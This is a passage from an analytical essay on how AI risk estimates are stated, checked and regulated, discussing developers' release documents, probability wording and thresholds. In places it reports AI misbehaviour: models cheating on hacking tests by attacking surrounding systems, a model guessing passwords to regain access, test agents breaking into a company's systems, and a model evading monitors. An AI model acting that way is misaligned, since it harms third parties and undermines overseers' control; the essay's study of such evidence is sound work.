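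Crime data could test some of the remaining assumptions. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to detect a rise that large, but would find it harder to show what caused it, because AI systems improve continually and attackers change their methods for other reasons.

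When there is nothing to compare a model with, analysts can still vary its inputs and see how its output changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. In the ransomware model, the interval for the number of criminal groups runs from 3.7 to 57.8, a factor of about 16, and the one for the chance of spreading through a victim's network from 45% to 86%, a factor of about two. Since the model multiplies these numbers, better data on the number of groups could narrow the result much more than better data on spread. Across the nine scenarios, though, Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single study would remove most of it.

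Sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but a stable conclusion can still be wrong, for example if every version of the model leaves out the same type of attack.

The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models with different structures. Two models might give estimates of $100 million and $1 billion for yearly damage, but both predict that monitoring users would reduce it more than training employees would. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than the absolute figures. That seems right for choosing between safeguards, but the agreement doesn't help a developer decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the system, because the developer's limit may lie between the two estimates.

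### Why a lower bound can't show that a system is safe

A risk model covers only the scenarios that someone thought of and had time to analyse. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on the total risk. Even in cybersecurity, where experts have catalogued attacks for years, models cover only some of the possible scenarios. Coverage is even harder to judge for loss of control over AI, which has no historical examples.

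A safety conclusion needs an upper bound on risk, and an incomplete set of scenarios gives only a lower bound. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the yearly chance of a major attack is below 2%. Its analysts examine six scenarios and find a combined chance of 0.5%. If they have left out other scenarios, they know only that the total risk is at least 0.5%. It could be 0.6% or 30%, so the developer can't conclude that it is below 2%.

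A lower bound can support the opposite conclusion. If the six scenarios had a combined chance of 3%, the developer should withhold the model without examining any others, since adding scenarios could only raise the total.

This reasoning holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. SaferAI's cyber models omit novel attacks, which lowers their totals. But they also assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their own methods, which raises the totals. Murray and colleagues make these assumptions because people still find ways around safeguards and attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Still, an estimate with omissions in both directions is neither a lower nor an upper bound unless someone can show which omissions matter more.

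To get an upper bound on the total risk, the developer also has to bound the risk from scenarios it hasn't listed. Past data sometimes help. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can have been so far. That limit no longer applies once a new AI system gives more people the necessary skills. In the example with the 2% limit, the listed scenarios account for 0.5%, so the developer would have to argue that all other routes to a major attack add less than 1.5%. It could publish that figure separately, with its reasons, so that outside experts could challenge it by proposing scenarios the analysts had missed.

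## How developers, governments and critics use these statements

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stated the risks in words when they released major models in the summer of 2026. Their release documents contain many numbers, but most are test results.

### The wording of the conclusions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the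 threshold, but that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The launch-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

With each model release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers "alignment risk", the risk of serious harm from a model acting against people's intentions.

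| Date | Conclusion | Number given | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic: alignment risk is "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview | None | Serious harm from a misaligned model, though one case could be bad luck |
| 24 July | Anthropic: the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons is "low but still not negligible" | None | An attack using such a weapon made with the model's help, though one case could be bad luck |
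| 24 July | Anthropic: Opus 5 does not cross the threshold for automating AI research | No sustained doubling of the pace of progress | A sustained doubling caused by AI, or a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers |
| 7 August | OpenAI: Critical cyber abilities "cannot" be ruled out | None | Evidence available that day that Astra fell well short |
| 1 September | OpenAI: Astra meets the Critical threshold | 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws | Repeated failure by outside testers to reproduce the abilities |
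| 1 September | OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of ways around its safeguards | Severe harm through Astra, though one case could be bad luck |
| 3 September | OpenAI: Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 tasks | A fair repeat in which Astra got more flags |

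The companies rarely spell out what would count against a conclusion, so most entries in the last column are inferences from the wording.

An evaluator could honestly say that she "cannot rule out" something whether her credence in it is 2% or 90%. The phrase can still trigger precautions, because it makes sense to secure a model before anyone is sure how dangerous it is. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. But outsiders could not score the statement for accuracy. If OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it was 70% sure Astra would prove to be at the Critical level, that forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.09 when OpenAI found 25 days later that Astra was at that level.

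Conclusions about thresholds are easier to check because they describe what a model can do, and outsiders with access can repeat the tests. However, a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" doesn't show how close the decision was. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 cannot stand in for the rare experts who would be needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Opus 5 had done about as well as Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, or slightly better on automated biology tests, but Anthropic still rated it the weaker of the two. This was partly because of three trial runs of a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other, where it got stuck checking its own work.

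Three runs are very little evidence. If the models were equally good and exactly one run was going to succeed, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be the Mythos run. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that the results a smart user could get from the model are what matter, and that no such user would let it waste eight hours of an expensive one-day study. Anthropic could have shown how much doubt remained by adding a credence to its verdict, since "not crossed (80%)" and "not crossed (99%)" would justify very different precautions.

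The risk can also rise while a label such as "very low" stays the same. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It rates the closely related alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low" too, but higher than for models of Opus 4.6's generation. In June, Anthropic (2026) similarly described Claude Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If "very low" covers everything from 0.001% to 1%, the risk could have risen a thousandfold without a change of label. Readers would learn much more from even a rough estimate such as "about twice as high".

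Rating a new model by comparing it with an earlier one can also repeat a mistake in the earlier model's rating. Anthropic rates Opus 5's alignment risk as very low, the same rating it gave Claude Fable 5, largely because Opus 5 is no more capable overall and seems no worse aligned. If the risk from Fable 5 is ten times what Anthropic believes, its estimate for Opus 5 is probably too low by a similar factor.

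### Numbers that are not probabilities of harm

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes numerical thresholds for several biology tests. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a human protein. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40, which measures how well it predicts these changes, not the probability of harm. Converting the score into a risk would require estimating how much more likely an attack becomes when a model reaches 0.60. That kind of estimate is also the weak step in SaferAI's models of cybercrime.

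Results with no observed failures need equally careful interpretation. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. If Astra had not tried to cheat in 100 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be about 3%, and that limit would apply only to the simulation.

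The Opus 5 card also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during Anthropic's internal use, the model tried to get around a restriction or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. An early version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic thinks these actions were attempts to finish the user's task and don't reflect significant risk. This frequency is useful because Anthropic can measure it again for the next model, but it doesn't show how many such attempts would do damage.

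Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is harder for outsiders to check. Opus 5 beats the highest human standard on all but two of the tasks that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous research ability, so they can no longer serve that purpose. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of research speed, which it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons. It gives a 95% range for Opus 5's general capability score (162.1, with a range of 158.0 to 167.3) but not for its judgments of "very low" and "low".

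### What an incident can show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so the incident does not contradict what OpenAI later concluded about Astra. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Outsiders can't observe what would have happened, but they could run similar agents with those safeguards in a copy of the test environment.

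The incident did show that a conclusion about releasing a model can leave out an important source of harm. A developer could be right that its customers can't do much damage with a model and still cause damage itself while testing one. OpenAI now says its safeguards have to cover both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model, during development as well as after release.

An incident rarely refutes a probability, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but it can still be strong evidence. Suppose one assessor put the chance of a serious break-in this quarter at 2% and another put it at 20%. If a break-in happens, it favours the second assessor's figure by ten to one. Someone who was 90% sure that the first figure was right, and gave the second the other 10%, should now be only about 47% sure of the first.

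She would have more trouble explaining a series of such events. If she gave 2% to each of 20 independent events and three happened, her figures would imply only a 0.7% chance of three or more. This calculation would be impossible if she had only called each risk "low".

Developers could build a series like this from events that resolve soon. At each release, they could give a probability that outside testers will find a reliable way around the safeguards within 90 days, and another that the rate of flagged actions will exceed a stated level. They should choose the events in advance, because otherwise developers and critics will each remember the outcomes that support their view. Bad scores on these questions would be a good reason to distrust a developer's claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low", though good scores would not prove that it can estimate that risk.

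### Fixing the meaning of words

Intelligence analysts have struggled with vague words for probability for decades. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a later exercise, 23 NATO officers gave percentages for a list of such phrases. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others.

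Several organizations have since given the words fixed probability ranges. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. American and British intelligence analysts have their own scales.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
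| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |

A 2024 proposal recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, at least in public statements. The terms cover overlapping ranges, so "unlikely" means "at most 33%". That suits safety conclusions, which usually need an upper limit on risk. But the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-billion chance would get the same label, even though 1% is ten times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example and one in a billion is far below it. The proposal acknowledges that such extreme estimates may need numbers.

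Readers also don't follow the scales closely. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People placed terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" much closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, even when they could consult its definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the word helped. A developer that prefers words could therefore write "very unlikely (below 0.1%)".

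The IPCC uses a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. AI developers would benefit from the same separation, since a risk rating of "very low" doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Opus 5 card mentions confidence mainly by comparison with earlier models. Anthropic writes that the model's ability to act covertly does not make the company less confident in its rating than it was for those models, but readers don't learn how confident it was then.

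### What laws and proposed thresholds require

Laws have so far required developers to assess risks without specifying how. The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU AI Act, calls for risk modelling and risk estimation. As Jackson and colleagues point out, it calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and experts have not agreed on what they are. The Code lets developers express an estimate in words or numbers, so "probability: unlikely" can be enough.

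California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires them to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report serious incidents. The California definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so two developers could both comply even if one tolerates a yearly risk of one in 100 and the other one in a million.

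At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers voluntarily agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. Jackson and colleagues find that the resulting thresholds are mostly qualitative or based on capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. They argue that regulators can't enforce such phrases consistently.

Other industries have numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, proposed in 2001 that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should be no more than one in 5,000 per year. An accident of that size is close to California's definition of a catastrophe, so a regulator could apply the same limit to AI. It would first have to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If the limit applied to each model, 30 models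 that just met it would together have about a 0.6% chance per year of causing such an accident.

Showing that a model meets the limit is harder. By the rule of three used for clean tests, supporting a claim of one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 model-years without a catastrophe. A developer would have to rely on a risk model instead, and a regulator might reasonably doubt that an analyst can distinguish one in 5,000 from one in 500.

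A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by using the risk limit to choose a capability threshold. Suppose analysts estimate that a model able to break into hospital networks unaided would bring a yearly risk of one in 2,000 without safeguards. To meet the limit of one in 5,000, safeguards would have to cut that risk by 60%. The regulator could then test whether a model has the ability and how strong its safeguards are, which is much easier than measuring the risk. The estimate of one in 2,000 would still be doubtful, but it would be public, and experts could argue about it before any company's model depended on it.

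*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, standard in other fields, in which an organization first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and then compares the two. The paper finds that safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize the risk" combines the estimate and the comparison, so a reader who disagrees can't tell whether the dispute is about the size of the risk or about how much risk is acceptable.

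### Should governments act on such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of extinction from AI may be useful to researchers and companies, but they don't think governments should base policy on them. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they look for a way to justify such a forecast to a sceptic. They think past cases can't justify one, because extinction from AI has no usable reference class.

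A good theory could make up for this, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe will arrive. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far less reliable than the ones about asteroids, and the comparison does not address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

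That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that participants in the persuasion tournament gave for their forecasts and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They also don't think a forecaster's record can help, because they argue that nobody can measure skill at judging such rare events.

Their conclusion about policy also depends on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, if a government restricted the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the companies and users who lost out would be entitled to an explanation. A forecaster's 10% estimate, given without reasons, would not provide one.

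This is a strong case against basing a costly ban on a survey median, especially since naming a cause in the question doubled one such median. It is weaker against estimates for more ordinary harms. Cyberattacks, for example, have base rates, and researchers can test some of the assumptions used to model them. The principle can also support restrictions, because a decision to allow a dangerous technology rests on a belief that the risk is tolerable, which the people exposed to it may reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. But governments often stop companies from endangering others before anyone has been hurt, and rarely with certain evidence.

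Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has judged its probability, but others can't compare that judgment with their own. Forecasts can also be informative when no reference class is obvious. On Metaculus, the combined forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine by the end of 2022 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and about 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Anyone following the forecast could see the danger growing, although this is only one success, on a question that resolved within months.

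Policy decisions also imply probability estimates, even when officials never write one down. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2%, so a government that weighs costs against expected benefits and rejects the rule is acting as if the chance is lower. Calculating this threshold narrows the disagreement, because people who say 1% and people who say 10% should both support the rule. Officials would still owe the public their reasons for thinking the chance is above 0.2%, as Narayanan and Kapoor would insist, but they would not have to defend an exact estimate.

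### Who benefits from a high or low estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about existential risk. These are good reasons to ask who gave an estimate, but they don't show how far to lower it. Forecasters have also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which is a reason to raise some estimates.

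A developer assessing its own model has the opposite incentive, since a low estimate makes the model easier to sell and a vague one is hard to prove wrong. Publishing a number can also create legal risk. If a company publishes an estimate of a 2% risk of a major attack and one happens, the victims' lawyers can argue that it knew of the danger. The phrase "low but not negligible" is much safer for the company, although it may describe the same belief.

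Scoring would not remove this incentive by itself. Suppose a developer privately puts the yearly risk of a major attack at 1% but publishes 0.1%. By its own estimate, there is a 99% chance that no attack will happen and the published figure will score better than the honest one. On average, the false figure gets a worse logarithmic score, but only by about 0.014 per forecast. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice only for someone who cares more about the score than about whatever else depends on the number, and a developer may have billions of dollars depending on a release.

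Developers can also influence a verdict by choosing the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it reworded its definition of the ability to help create new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a critic objected that the new wording set a higher bar, so a model that fell short of it might still have met the old one. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks of releasing Opus 4.8 remained low given its safeguards. OpenAI has replaced two of its biology tests and expects to revise the thresholds for the new ones. It had good reasons, including a clue in one test that let some versions of the model work out how many answers were correct. But a threshold is more convincing if the developer publishes it before seeing the model's score and, after changing a definition, reports results under both the old and new versions.

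Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI reported that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. Anthropic reported that alignment risk had risen. A decline in how well OpenAI can monitor its own model seems a poor selling point, though a cynic could say that a frightening ability is also good advertising. Vague wording may also be honest, because a safety team with no defensible way to choose between 0.01% and 1% would mislead readers by printing either figure alone, although it could print the whole range.

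Jackson and colleagues recommend combining numerical risk models with independent evaluation, and disclosing different amounts of detail to different audiences. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's confidential evidence could publish a probability without revealing that evidence. She would have less reason than the developer to understate it, if the developer had not chosen her and could not replace her after an unwelcome answer.
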